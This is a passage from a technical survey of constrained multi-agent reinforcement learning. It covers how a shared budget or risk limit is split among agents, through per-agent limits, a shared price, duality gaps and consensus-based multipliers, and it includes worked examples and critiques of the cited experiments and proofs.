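Value curves and joint optimization both require the planner to know how each agent's environment works. Gu and colleagues removed this requirement in 2021 with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which learn from experience and allow agents to affect one another's states. However, both algorithms need the per-agent limits as inputs. A designer could set limits of 7, 4 and 1, but neither algorithm would calculate those limits or move unused budget from one agent to another.

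The theory behind both algorithms relies on small steps. If no policy changes much, data from the old policies can predict the cost of the new ones. Gu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for each agent i:

new cost of i ≤ old cost of i + estimated effect of i's own change + ν · (sum of all agents' changes)

The size of a change is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, taken in the state where they differ most. The last term is a safety margin for everything the estimate leaves out.

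In each round, the agents update one after another in random order. Each agent looks for the policy that most improves the team's reward, given the changes that earlier agents have made in that round. It must keep its own bound below its limit, and its change must be small enough that the other agents' bounds still hold. Gu and colleagues prove that under this procedure the team's reward never falls and every agent meets its limits after every round. If the limits add up to a shared budget, the group stays within that budget too.

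The proof requires exact knowledge of how good and how costly every action is in every state. It also requires a starting policy that already meets the limits. And the safety margin is enormous. The factor ν is

ν = 4γ·A / (1 − γ)²

where A is the largest amount by which one action can change the expected cost. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600, so even a total change of 0.001 adds almost 40 units to the bound. Agents that followed this rule would hardly learn at all.

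The version for neural networks therefore drops the margin. MACPO limits the average change over sampled states instead of the largest change, and replaces the reward and cost functions with linear approximations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an update can then break a limit. When this happens, MACPO takes a step that only reduces the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent its own multipliers and adjusts them in a few gradient steps per update, which may not be enough early in training. The theorem doesn't cover either of these practical algorithms.

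The evidence for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian is experimental. Gu and colleagues simulated robots whose body parts were controlled by different agents, and trained each method with five random seeds. Some runs began with unsafe policies, so the theorem would not have applied to those runs anyway. Both methods soon brought the cost close to zero, while three methods without constraints mostly exceeded the limits. One of these, HAPPO, had the highest reward on every task. MACPO reduced costs more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which usually got higher reward.

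### Revising the limits between rounds of learning

A designer who doesn't know the right limits can start with a guess and correct it. Under a per-agent limit, each learner's own multiplier λᵢ estimates what another unit would be worth to it. The designer can collect these numbers from time to time and move budget toward the learners with high values:

dᵢ ← dᵢ + η · (λᵢ − average λ)

The total stays the same because the corrections add up to zero. Starting from 4 units each with η = 0.5, the three learners report 6, 3 and 0, and their limits become 5.5, 4 and 2.5. Welfare rises from 60 to 66.75, and a second revision brings it to 68.4, close to the maximum of 69. This assumes the learners report truthfully and their multipliers have settled. If the designer collects the reports while all the multipliers are still at their starting value of zero, the limits don't change.

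Fox and colleagues apply a related idea to devices that share an edge server. Their method, DCC, gives device i a limit θᵢ on how often it may send tasks to the server. DCC sets these limits to balance the benefit of using the server against the congestion, and they don't have to add up to a fixed budget.

Each device adjusts its policy continually and its multiplier less often, and keeps the same limit for a long time. While the limits stay fixed, each device assumes that the others use theirs in full. If ten devices may each send tasks 20% of the time, a device that sends one expects 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 devices on the server, including itself. This assumption lets it learn without observing the others. Fox and colleagues prove that the simplification is exact if delay grows in proportion to the number of extra senders, and bound the error otherwise.

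A looser limit helps the device that receives it but slows down the other devices that use the server. To compare the two effects, the method evaluates each device once with the current limits, once with its own limit changed slightly, and once with the other devices' limits changed slightly. The number of evaluations per device does not grow with the size of the system.

Fox and colleagues started all limits at zero, so no device could use the server, and revised them five times. They averaged the results over 15 randomly generated toy environments per setting and compared DCC with two other methods:

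- **Independent Q-learning**, in which devices learn separately without limits, did worse at every system size. The devices quickly settled into overusing the server, and in larger systems they would have done better never to use it.
- **MAPPO**, which trains with a central critic, was competitive in small systems but fell behind as the number of devices grew. With about six times as much training, it came close to DCC in a system of 10 devices.

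When Fox and colleagues started from limits near the final values instead of zero, the devices did better early on, but after five revisions the results were almost the same, so a poor first guess did little lasting harm. The experiments don't show how much the revisions contribute, because the only fixed limits tested were zero. A constant, moderate limit for every device might have done nearly as well, especially since the devices were fairly similar.

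Fox and colleagues also did not compare different intervals between revisions, but their design gives two reasons to revise the limits rarely. Each revision requires new rounds of training for every device, and the comparison is only meaningful once the devices have adapted to their current limits. If demand changes faster than the devices can learn, the limits will always be out of date.

### Reallocating while the agents act

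Even the right limits can waste resources during operation. In an example from de Nijs, a heater keeps its permission to draw power in an hour when the house is already warm.

The obvious remedy is to divide the remaining budget again at every step. Boutilier and Lu tried this on their small advertising problem, and none of 100 campaigns exceeded the budget. With the tightest budget, the average value rose slightly, from 8,210 to 8,579. On the large problem, however, reallocation reduced the value by 10 to 12%, to less than an equal split achieved.

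A proof by de Nijs suggests one way this can happen. Suppose 100 agents share 100 units, and each can either earn nothing safely or gamble. Each agent that gambles has a 50% chance of needing 2 units, which earn it a small reward if it gets them and a large penalty if it doesn't. A plan based on expected use lets everyone gamble, but demand then exceeds supply 46% of the time, as with the hundred machines. Replanning then can only change which agents suffer the penalty. Since the penalty can be any size, replanning can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, which lets only half the agents gamble.

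Replanning doesn't fix the problem with hard limits either. Suppose the budget is one unit, and each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of being able to use it, but only if it makes a small effort first. A fixed plan assigns the unit to one agent, so the others make no effort. The unit is then used 1% of the time, however often the planner revises the plan. If all 100 agents made the effort, at least one could use the unit 63% of the time.

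These are worst cases, and large groups of similar agents do much better. Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2022) study a policy that repeatedly solves a simplified allocation problem for N statistically identical processes. They prove that its shortfall from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The gambling example follows the same pattern if the penalty stays fixed, with on average about 2% of agents going short in a group of 100 but only 0.2% in a group of 10,000.

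De Nijs's own solution is an arbiter, a program that checks the agents' chosen actions before they take effect. If the actions together would exceed the limit, the arbiter replaces some of them to get the combination with the highest expected value that stays within the limit. The agents also account for the arbiter when they plan, so they learn to avoid situations where having an action replaced would greatly reduce expected value.

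In simulated heating problems, two arbiter methods allocated the budget dynamically. The better one's results did not differ significantly from those of the best fixed allocation with hard limits. Both arbiter methods avoided the exponential growth in computing time that comes with hard fixed limits.

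## Pricing the budget with one shared multiplier

A designer who divides the budget in advance has to know what another unit is worth to each agent. The designer can instead keep a single limit on the total and charge every agent the same price λ per unit of cost. Each agent then chooses how much to use, and the designer only has to find the right price.

One price is enough because of the form of the Lagrangian. With a shared budget d, it is

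L(π, λ) = Σᵢ Jᵢ(πᵢ) − λ · (Σᵢ Cᵢ(πᵢ) − d)

In a separable problem, agent i's reward and cost depend only on its own policy, so the terms can be regrouped by agent:

L(π, λ) = Σᵢ [Jᵢ(πᵢ) − λ·Cᵢ(πᵢ)] + λ·d

Each bracket involves one agent and λ·d is fixed, so if every agent maximizes its own bracket, the group maximizes the whole expression. This method, called dual decomposition, turns one problem with N agents into N ordinary single-agent problems with the modified reward r − λ·c.

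### One price for three learners

At price λ, learner i maximizes aᵢ·x − x²/2 − λ·x, so it uses aᵢ − λ units, or none if λ is above aᵢ. When all three learners use some units, their total use is 21 − 3λ, which equals 12 at λ = 3. The learners then use 7, 4 and 1 units, which is the best split found earlier. Its welfare is 69, compared with 60 for the equal split.

To find this price, the designer can use the same update as for a single learner, with the group's total in place of one agent's use:

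λ ← max(0, λ + β · (total use − 12))

With β = 0.2 and a starting price of zero, the first rounds are:

| Round | Price | First | Second | Third | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 8.20 | 5.20 | 2.20 | 15.60 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 7.48 | 4.48 | 1.48 | 13.44 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 7.19 | 4.19 | 1.19 | 12.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 7.08 | 4.08 | 1.08 | 12.23 | 0.23 |

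The learners report only how much they use and receive only a price. Nobody has to know the values of a.

The group is over its limit in all of these rounds. The price is β times the sum of all past overruns, so to raise it from 0 to 3 the learners must overrun by 3/0.2 = 15 units in total. A smaller step increases the total overrun, to 30 units at β = 0.1. If the price starts at 10 instead, the learners begin by using nothing and approach the limit from below without exceeding it, but they lose some reward along the way.

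The step size β also has to shrink as a group of similar agents grows, because total use reacts more strongly to the price. For the single learner with a = 10 and a budget of 6, β = 1 gives the right price of 4 after one update. With three learners, a price increase of 1 removes up to 3 units of use instead of 1, so the same step makes the price alternate between 0 and 9 forever, and total use alternates between 21 units and 1.

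### A market for risk

The priced resource can also be non-physical, such as the allowed probability of failure in Ono and Williams (2009), *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*. In one of their examples, an unmanned water tanker and an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire. The mission fails if either is lost, and the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of failure. Both aircraft do their jobs better at low altitude, where the danger is greater, but the tanker gains more from flying low, so it should get most of the allowed risk.

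Boole's inequality lets the operator limit the sum of the individual chances of failure instead. If Δᵢ is agent i's allowed probability of failure and S is the limit for the whole system, it is enough to require

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N ≤ S

This has the same form as the limit of 12 units. Let Jᵢ(Δᵢ) now be the lowest cost that agent i can achieve with risk Δᵢ. Given a price p, each agent chooses the Δᵢ that minimizes

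Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + p·Δᵢ

and reports it as its demand. If total demand is above S, the price goes up, and if it is below S, the price goes down. Economists call this process tâtonnement. If the agents want less than S even when risk is free, the price stays at zero. If they want more than S at every price, no plan can meet the limit.

Ono and Williams call their algorithm MIRA, for Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation. Its main change to the classical process is the price update. A fixed proportional step, as in the table above, is slow and converges only under restrictive conditions. MIRA instead treats the search as finding the root of

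Σᵢ Δᵢ(p) − S = 0

and uses Brent's method, which combines repeated halving of the price range with faster steps based on earlier results. One of these faster steps draws a straight line between two known points. In the three-learner example, prices of 0 and 4 lead to total use of 21 and 9 units, and the line between those points reaches 12 at exactly λ = 3.

Brent's method only needs total demand to change continuously with the price. To show that the resulting plan is optimal, Ono and Williams's longer report, *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (2009), assumes more:

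- The agents' movements follow known linear equations, with random disturbances from a known distribution such as a Gaussian.
- Costs and safety constraints are convex, so each further unit of risk saves an agent no more than the one before.
- The system's cost is the sum of the agents' costs, and only the risk limit connects the agents.
- Each agent takes the price as given and does not try to influence it.

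Ono and Williams compared MIRA with a central planner and with tâtonnement using a fixed proportional step. They ran each method ten times per group size with randomly generated constraints. The average computing times in seconds were:

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |
| Central planner | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Proportional step | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |

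The proportional step was slower than central planning at every size, so splitting the problem did not save time without a good price update. MIRA was 2.2, 3.5 and 8.5 times as fast as the central planner. Those factors are close to the number of agents, and the agents computed their plans in parallel, so much of the gain may come from the extra processors. The times also exclude communication delays.

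In a later paper, Williams and Ono (2010), in *Decentralized chance-constrained finite-horizon*, prove that MIRA can find the same solution as the central planner. MIRA still has a central module that sets the price, but it typically takes less than 0.1% of the computing time. (Agents can also agree on a price by exchanging messages with their neighbours.)

Boole's inequality is close to exact when failures are rare and independent. If two aircraft each have a 0.05% risk of failure, the risk that at least one fails is 0.099975%, almost exactly the 0.1% allowed. But if the same gusts would bring down both, that risk could be as low as 0.05%, leaving half the allowance unused.

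MIRA is a planning method, and Brent's method suits planners better than learners. A planner can calculate the total demand at a new multiplier exactly, while a learner has to retrain after every change and gets only a noisy estimate of the total. If noise makes a total of 12.1 look like 11.9, the search can discard the part of the range that contains the correct multiplier.

### When demand jumps

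Parimi and Williams (2026), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, adapt the market to robots that navigate by camera. Reinforcement learning supplies estimates of the distance and risk between waypoints, and the robots share one limit on their total estimated risk. At each price p, a robot looks for the path with the lowest value of

length + p · risk

Parimi and Williams's algorithm, WALRIS, searches for the multiplier by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It lowers the upper end when the robots stay within the risk limit and raises the lower end when they exceed it. A separate search handles collisions between robots. In their illustrations, the robots make wide detours around the hazard when the risk limit is zero and cut through the centre when it is looser. They report higher success rates than earlier methods, some of which ban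 every risky stretch.

Paths are discrete, so demand for risk no longer changes continuously with the multiplier. Suppose two identical robots can each save 10 steps by taking a shortcut that uses 3 units of risk, and the limit is 4 units. If the multiplier is below 3.33 steps per unit of risk, both take the shortcut and use 6 units, which exceeds the limit. If it is higher, neither does. The best fixed plan sends one robot through the shortcut, but no multiplier makes only one robot prefer it. WALRIS handles these jumps by keeping the best allocation it has found within the limit, which may leave some of the risk budget unused.

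If the limit applies only to expected risk, randomization solves the problem. Each robot takes the shortcut with probability 2/3, so together they use 4 units of risk and save 13.3 steps on average. The price has to be exactly 3.33. At that price both paths are equally good for a robot, so the price alone doesn't determine how often to take each one.

The robots can toss separate coins here because the expected totals depend only on how often each robot takes the shortcut, not on whether they take it at the same time. The same is true of every separable problem with a limit on expected cost, so pricing has no duality gap in these problems.

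### Two agents and one coin

When rewards or costs depend on the agents' joint actions, having each agent randomize independently may not be enough. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both act and nothing otherwise. The cost is 1 if at least one of them acts, as when a shared machine has to be switched on, and the expected cost must be at most 1/2.

If both agents can see the same coin, they can both act on heads and both rest on tails. Their expected reward and expected cost are then both 0.5. If they randomize independently, acting with probabilities p and q, they solve

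maximize p·q subject to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) ≤ 1/2

The best choice is p = q = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The agents then act together only 8.6% of the time, so they earn about 0.086. In another 41.4% of cases one agent acts alone, which costs 1 and earns nothing.

No value of the multiplier λ leads to this solution. When λ is below 1, the best response is for both agents always to act, which uses twice the budget, and when λ is above 1, it is for neither to act. At λ = 1, both responses give a Lagrangian of 0.5, while the best independent policy gives 0.086. The difference, about 0.414, is the duality gap. An algorithm that adjusts λ will therefore keep switching between exceeding the budget and never acting, however long it trains.

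### The product-policy constraint

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show the general source of the difficulty in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by its occupation measure ν(s, a), the discounted share of time the agents spend in state s taking joint action a. Expected rewards and costs are linear in ν. For a single agent, the conditions that ν must meet are also linear, so the constrained problem is a linear program with no duality gap.

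A product policy adds a further condition. For two agents, it is

ν(s, a₁, a₂) · ν(s) = ν(s, a₁) · ν(s, a₂)

Each factor on the right is the time one agent spends on its action, whatever the other does. The condition requires the two choices to be independent in every state. It is quadratic, and the policies that meet it do not form a convex set. For example, "both always act" and "neither ever acts" are product policies, but a half-and-half mixture of the two is not, because each agent's choice then reveals the other's.

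Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind. The difficulty arises only when several agents face a limit. A team without limits always has a deterministic optimal policy, and every deterministic policy is a product policy. With limits, there is a gap exactly when no optimal joint policy is a product policy.

Their own example also has two agents, who each choose 0 or 1 at every step and earn a reward of 1 if they match. It sets minimum scores instead of maximum costs. One score counts the times both choose 0, the other counts the times both choose 1, and each discounted total must be at least 1/8. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 2.

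Agents that share a coin flip can match every time and earn 2 while meeting both minimums. If they randomize independently, they can earn at most 5/4, which is 3/4 less, by each choosing 0 with probability 1/4 (or each with probability 3/4). Whatever the multipliers, the best response is for both agents always to choose 0 or both always to choose 1, and either policy leaves one score at zero. In simulation, the multiplier-based algorithm alternated between these two policies and never met both minimums.

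These policies depend only on the current state. If the agents also knew the step number, they could both choose 0 on the fourth step and 1 on all the others. The fourth step has a weight of exactly 1/8, so both minimums hold and the agents earn the full 2. The step number can therefore replace a shared coin in a repeated task, but not when there is only one decision to make.

### How the gap affects violations

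Methods that alternate between updating policies and updating prices are known as primal-dual methods. For a method of this type run for T rounds, Chen and colleagues give the bound

Σₖ Λₖ · average of max(0, ξₖ − Vₖ) ≤ constant/√T + 2Δ

Here Vₖ is the total for score k, ξₖ is its minimum, Λₖ is a cap on its multiplier and Δ is the duality gap. The first term on the right shrinks as training continues, but 2Δ does not, so the bound allows the policies to break their limits even after unlimited training.

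The bound as printed is too tight. In the matching example, independent fair coins give both scores a total of 1/2, which exceeds the minimum by 3/8, so the formula for the cap gives Λₖ ≈ 14.7. Every round's policy misses one minimum by 1/8, so the left side of the bound stays at about 1.83, while the right side falls towards 2Δ = 1.5. The proof chooses a separate comparison multiplier for each round, but an earlier step requires the same one in every round.

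The argument does work if we average the scores over all rounds before counting any shortfall. In the example, both scores average 1, far above 1/8. But this average describes agents that pick the same training round at random and both follow its policy, which again requires a shared coin. Designers can often provide one by giving the agents the same random seed before deployment. The limits then hold on average over many runs, though any single run may violate a limit.

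### A conflicting theorem for teams

Khan and Subramanian (2023) reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*. They state a theorem that there is no duality gap in problems where team members see different parts of the environment. Their companion paper, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023), contains the same result.

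Khan and Subramanian specify that the agents randomize independently, "without any common randomness", which rules out joint randomization as an explanation for the difference. The agents' policies may use the whole history, including the step number, so the matching example is not a counterexample to their theorem.

The coin example is one if it ends after the agents act once. It meets the theorem's assumptions because costs are bounded and the agents can stay strictly within the limit by never acting. Yet the best independent policy earns 0.086, while the best bound from any price is 0.5.

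The proof seems to go wrong by treating the set of independent policies as convex and the Lagrangian as a convex function on that set. If two agents each choose "always act" or "never act" with equal probability, independently of each other, their joint policy is still independent, but they act together only a quarter of the time. Sharing one random choice would make them act together half the time, which matches the average of the two original policies, but the joint policy would no longer be independent. The theorem would therefore need a shared source of randomness, or some other restriction that excludes cases like this one.

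Khan and Subramanian also use the theorem to design a learning algorithm in which the multipliers change more slowly than the policies, but they leave testing it to future work. They note that even with the correct multipliers, a best response may break the limits, as with the robots that were indifferent between two paths.

### Training without a price

Since the gap comes from using prices, Chen and colleagues also propose a primal method, which changes the policies directly. In each round, it checks the limits in random order. If a score falls below its limit by more than a set tolerance, all agents take a step that raises that score. If none does, they take a step that raises the reward.

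Each agent m updates its own policy by the rule

new πₘ(a | s) ∝ old πₘ(a | s) · exp(α · Qₘ(s, a))

where α is the step size and Qₘ(s, a) is the expected total of the chosen score or reward if agent m takes action a now and the others keep to their current policies. Since every agent changes only its own probabilities, the joint policy is always a product policy.

The method has its own error term, the advantage gap ζ. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the current policy's average, and ζ measures how far a joint action's advantage can differ from the sum of the agents' separate advantages. ζ is zero only if a joint action's value is a sum of one part per agent. The bounds on lost reward and on violations divide ζ by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this multiplies ζ by 10,000, so even ζ = 0.001 contributes on the order of 10, when the largest possible total is 100.

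Chen and colleagues prove that neither method is always better. In the matching example, the primal method comes close to the best independent policy if it starts reasonably near that policy and takes small steps. In simulations from five such starting points, the agents met both limits after about 2,500 rounds.

In the second example, the agents earn a reward of 1 only when both choose 0, and the single score counts all matches. The score's total must be at least 1.8 out of 2. The best policy is always to choose 0, and the primal-dual method finds it in the first round. The primal method can get stuck if the agents' starting probabilities of choosing 0 add up to 1. For example, if they start at 0.3 and 0.7, the first agent chooses 0 more often to match the second, and the second chooses it less often to match the first. They meet at 0.5 each, where neither can improve the score alone and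 the total is only 1.

These starting points include 0.5 for both agents, which is a natural default. The proof assumes exact values of Qₘ, but in practice sampling noise would probably push the agents away from this point.

Both methods have also been tested on a 4 by 4 grid in which two agents move to the same target while avoiding collisions. When the limit allows no collisions after the start, the best policy is deterministic and there is no duality gap. The primal-dual method reached the optimum within 3 rounds and the primal method within 70. Diddigi and colleagues' 2019 centralized method converged to a worse solution.

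When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit slightly, from −1 to −1.1, a gap appeared. All three methods became less stable and occasionally broke the limit, including the primal method, whose analysis doesn't involve the gap. The primal-dual and primal methods still came close to the best reward, and the primal-dual method got there faster. All these tests used two agents and a fully known environment, so they provide little evidence about larger teams that must learn from samples.

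## Keeping to the limit without a central controller

The price update in the three-learner example compares total use with 12 units, but in many systems nobody knows the total. A building's meter shows only that building's use, and a learner that uses 7 units can't tell whether the others have taken 5 or 11. Fixed per-agent limits avoid the problem, but they waste whatever an agent doesn't need. The agents can instead work out a common price by exchanging messages with their neighbours.

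### Averaging with neighbours

The basic tool is consensus. Each agent holds a number λᵢ and repeatedly moves it towards the average of its neighbours' numbers:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + ε · (average of the neighbours' λ − λᵢ)

Here ε is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose three agents form a line, so that only the middle one can talk to both of the others. With ε = 0.5, their numbers change like this:

| Round | Left | Middle | Right |
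|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3 | 2.63 |

The numbers converge to 3, although the ordinary average of 9, 0 and 3 is 4. The middle agent has two neighbours, so its number counts twice. To reach the ordinary average, the two agents on each link must give each other's numbers the same weight.

### From equal shares to a common price

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use consensus to set a multiplier for a separable problem. Each agent keeps its own copy λᵢ and compares its use with an equal share of the budget d:

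λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + α · (use of agent i − d/N))

The agents then average their copies with their neighbours' and repeat.

Without the averaging step, this rule enforces an equal split. The three learners would use 4 units each, with multipliers of 6, 3 and 0.

Averaging changes the result because the equal shares cancel out. If all the learners start a round with the same λ and average completely, the new value is

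λ + (α/N) · (total use − d)

as long as no copy hits zero. This is the central price update with β = α/N, although no learner has seen the total. With α = 0.6, the three local updates from a starting price of zero give 3.6, 1.8 and 0, which average to 1.8. The next round gives 2.52. These are the same prices that a central controller would set with β = 0.2, and they lead to the best split of 7, 4 and 1. The third learner uses less than its equal share, which pulls the common multiplier down and lets the first learner use more than 4 units.

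If the learners average only a little in each round, they end up between the two splits. Suppose all three are neighbours and the steps ε and α are both small. With ε = α, they use about 5.8, 4 and 2.2 units, and welfare is 67.6. With ε ten times as large as α, they use 6.8, 4 and 1.2 units, which is close to the best split.

The shape of the network also matters, because the averaging rule gives more weight to agents with more neighbours. If the learners form a line with the third in the middle, complete averaging leads to a multiplier of 2.25 instead of 3, and they use 14.25 units, 2.25 over the limit. With the first learner in the middle, the multiplier is 3.75 and they use only 9.75 units. Giving both directions of each link the same weight would fix this.

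### Policies that take the multiplier as an input

The multipliers keep changing while the agents act, and a learner can't retrain after every change. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues therefore make the multiplier λ part of the state. During training, the algorithm draws a random λ for each episode and rewards the agent with r − λ·c. The agent learns a single policy, π(s, λ), that acts more sparingly when λ is higher. Each agent can train alone, and a new budget requires no retraining, because the budget is used only to update the multipliers.

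Letting λ vary also helps when a fixed λ leaves an agent indifferent, as with the robots that could choose between two paths. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must divide its time between two areas. With the multipliers fixed at their correct values, the robot could stay in one area forever. But if the multiplier for the neglected area keeps rising, the robot eventually moves there. The multipliers then cycle instead of settling, and the policy switches with them.

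### How far the agents can exceed the limit

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the group's long-run average use:

total use ≤ d + L·√N·δ + L·N·|λ̄ − λ*| + N·e

L is the most that one agent's use can change when its multiplier changes by 1. The three added terms come from different errors:

- **Disagreement.** δ measures how far the agents' multipliers are from their weighted average λ̄.
- **The wrong common price.** λ* is the multiplier that a central controller would find.
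- **Imperfect learning.** e is the largest error in an agent's use that comes from its policy not being quite optimal.

In the long run, the disagreement is at most

δ ≤ α·σ·ρᵐ / (1 − ρᵐ)

where σ measures how much the agents' use differs, m is the number of averaging rounds per update, and ρ is the fraction of disagreement that can survive one averaging round. Smaller updates, more averaging and a better-connected network all reduce δ.

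Those remedies don't reduce the error in the common price. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that λ̄ approaches λ* if the updates gradually shrink, citing standard results. That holds when every agent has equal weight, but in the line with the third learner in the middle, λ̄ approaches 2.25 however small the updates are. L is 1 in this example, so the price term is 1 × 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 units, which equals the overrun.

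The bound also requires use to change smoothly with the multiplier. Exact best responses often jump, for example when a robot switches from a detour to a shortcut. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that a neural network smooths such jumps, but the smoothed policy is no longer an exact best response, so smoothing may add to e.

### The smart-grid experiments

In the experiments, each building has solar panels and a battery. Its agent observes the building's demand, the battery charge and the electricity price, and decides how much power to take from the grid and from the battery. It can also postpone demand. The buildings share a limit on their average grid use, set at 27% of peak demand. A second constraint requires each building to meet all its demand in the long run. Each building adjusts the multiplier for that constraint privately, and the theory doesn't cover it.

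Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested seven buildings in two loosely connected groups. One building in each group had twice the normal demand, so they trained just two policies, one for each building type. In the main test, the agents acted for 3,000 steps, with one round of averaging per step and α = ε = 0.01.

With consensus, the multipliers converged and the buildings met both constraints. Without it, the same policies kept grid use below the limit only by postponing more and more demand. Costs were also higher, and the two large buildings' multipliers rose to 15, the maximum allowed, and stayed there.

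The equal split explains this failure. The shared limit was 47.14 kWh, or 6.7 kWh per building. With consensus, the buildings used 44.9 kWh in total. If use was roughly proportional to demand, the large buildings needed about 10 kWh each and the others about 5. The shared limit was enough for all the buildings, but an equal share was too small for the large ones.

Consensus also worked with limits of 30% and 40% of peak demand, while the separate updates failed at both. At 20%, even consensus couldn't prevent a growing backlog.

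To test whether the policies need the multiplier as an input, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 policies with different fixed pairs of penalties, one for grid use and one for unmet demand. Only 7 pairs met the grid limit without a growing backlog. They then trained four standard multi-agent methods with one of those pairs. Two stayed near the grid limit and two overshot it. None of the four could adjust its penalties, so the comparison shows the value of adaptive penalties but not how their method compares with other constrained algorithms.

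Consensus performed almost as well as a central controller that updated one multiplier from the true total. Over ten paired runs with seven buildings, the average cost was 0.086% higher with consensus, and both versions always met the limit.

The experiment shows that consensus can find a workable allocation, but it hardly tests whether consensus finds the best one when the agents compete for every unit. The average multiplier was 1.49 with consensus and 2.11 with the central controller, yet grid use differed by only about 0.001 kWh. A building that must eventually meet all its demand has little control over its average grid use, which depends mainly on its demand and solar supply. Both versions also stayed about 5% under the limit.

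The violation bound adds little assurance here, and the buildings did far better than it guarantees. With seven agents and ε = 0.01, ρ is at least 0.988 even if every building communicates with every other. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues estimate L at 8.44 kWh. With that estimate, the disagreement term allows an overrun of at least 19 kWh, or 40% of the limit, even for σ = 1 kWh.

The limit applies only to average use, so a grid operator who needs a firm cap on peaks would have to add a capacity constraint or a runtime check.

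### Scaling to a thousand agents

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also ran systems of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. Running time grew in proportion to the number of agents, and the multipliers converged to a common value at every size. They compared costs with a central controller only for seven buildings, so they did not show that the gap stays under 0.2% with 1,000 agents.

Training the two policies took 27 minutes, regardless of how many buildings used them. The computation needed to train a central critic grows at least with the square of the number of agents, and a designer has to retrain the critic whenever an agent joins or leaves.

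These savings depend on the problem being separable and on each agent acting only on its own state and multiplier. The network also has to be connected, and its shape determines how quickly information about heavy use spreads. With ε = 0.01, the disagreement that shrinks most slowly takes about 360 averaging rounds to halve in a ring of 10 agents and about 3.5 million in a ring of 1,000. Adding links between distant agents or averaging more often would help, but both require more communication.

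### Lost and delayed messages

If all messages stop, the consensus rule falls back to an equal split of the budget. This keeps the group within its budget, provided each agent can manage with its share. Losing only some messages is harder to handle, because the agents then act on different information.

Agorio and colleagues study this case with five robots that patrol six zones. The zones need a robot present for 10% to 60% of the time. These are minimum requirements instead of a budget, but the multipliers work in the same way, rising when robots spend too little time in a zone.

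For each zone and time step, the robots pass on a single bit that records whether any robot was there. They don't share their positions. Each link works with probability p at every step, so a message may be delayed at several points along its route. After 100 steps, every robot uses the reports it has received to update its own copy of the six multipliers.

If a report hasn't arrived by then, the robot counts an occupied zone as empty and raises its multiplier too far. Since a multiplier is a running total, such errors would accumulate indefinitely. Agorio and colleagues therefore shrink the old multiplier by a small fraction κ before each update:

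λ ← max(0, (1 − κ)·λ + η · (required share − reported share))

Old errors now fade, and the expected error in a robot's multipliers is at most

η·D / (κ·T·p)

where D is the largest number of links between any two robots and T is the number of steps between updates. The error grows with distance and with unreliable links. A larger κ reduces it, but it also makes the multipliers forget genuine shortfalls. The theorem therefore guarantees each zone its required share only to within √(κM), where M is the number of zones. In the experiment, with κ = 0.01 and six zones, this is about 0.24. The guarantee is thus empty for the two zones that need a robot 10% and 20% of the time.

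In practice the robots met every requirement in all five runs of 40,000 steps. They could communicate at any distance with a clear line of sight, and within 5 metres through walls. When Agorio and colleagues reduced the range through walls to about 4 metres or less, the robots missed some requirements. One robot was often cut off from the others. An isolated robot treats every other zone as neglected, so it leaves its own to check on them.

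With a shared budget, the same kind of error would be more dangerous. If agents treated a missing report as zero use, they would underestimate the total, and the price would be too low.

Another approach is to exchange budget instead of prices. Doostmohammadian and Pequito (2025), in *Distributed Allocation and Resource Scheduling Algorithms Resilient to Link Failure*, let neighbouring agents transfer part of the resource according to what it is worth to each of them. In terms of rewards, the rule is

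dᵢ ← dᵢ + η · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (value of another unit to i − value of another unit to j)

Suppose the three learners start with 4 units each and are all neighbours, with η·w = 0.1. An extra unit is worth 6, 3 and 0 to them, so after one round they have 4.9, 4 and 3.1 units. The learners only transfer units among themselves, so the total is 12 after every round. The allocation approaches 7, 4 and 1.

A failed link only postpones a transfer. Delays don't change the total if both agents base the transfer on values from the same moment. The network can even split into separate parts, as long as it regularly reconnects. Doostmohammadian and Pequito contrast this approach with multiplier-based methods, which generally meet the limit only after they converge.

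This method is for optimization, not reinforcement learning, and it assumes that each agent knows how its costs depend on its share. Learners could use their own multipliers to estimate the value of another unit of budget, as a designer might when revising per-agent limits between rounds of training. If those estimates were wrong, the split would be poor, but the limits would still add up to 12. Each learner would still have to stay within its own limit.

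*Distributed Constraint-Coupled Optimization* (2025), which also deals with optimization, keeps the multipliers but changes how the agents reach agreement. It describes the method as inherently robust to lost packets and easy to adapt to agents that update at different times.

### When agents affect one another

If one agent's actions change another's states or rewards, a policy trained alone may fail once the other agents start to act. Agreeing on a price is then no longer enough, and the agents have to learn together.

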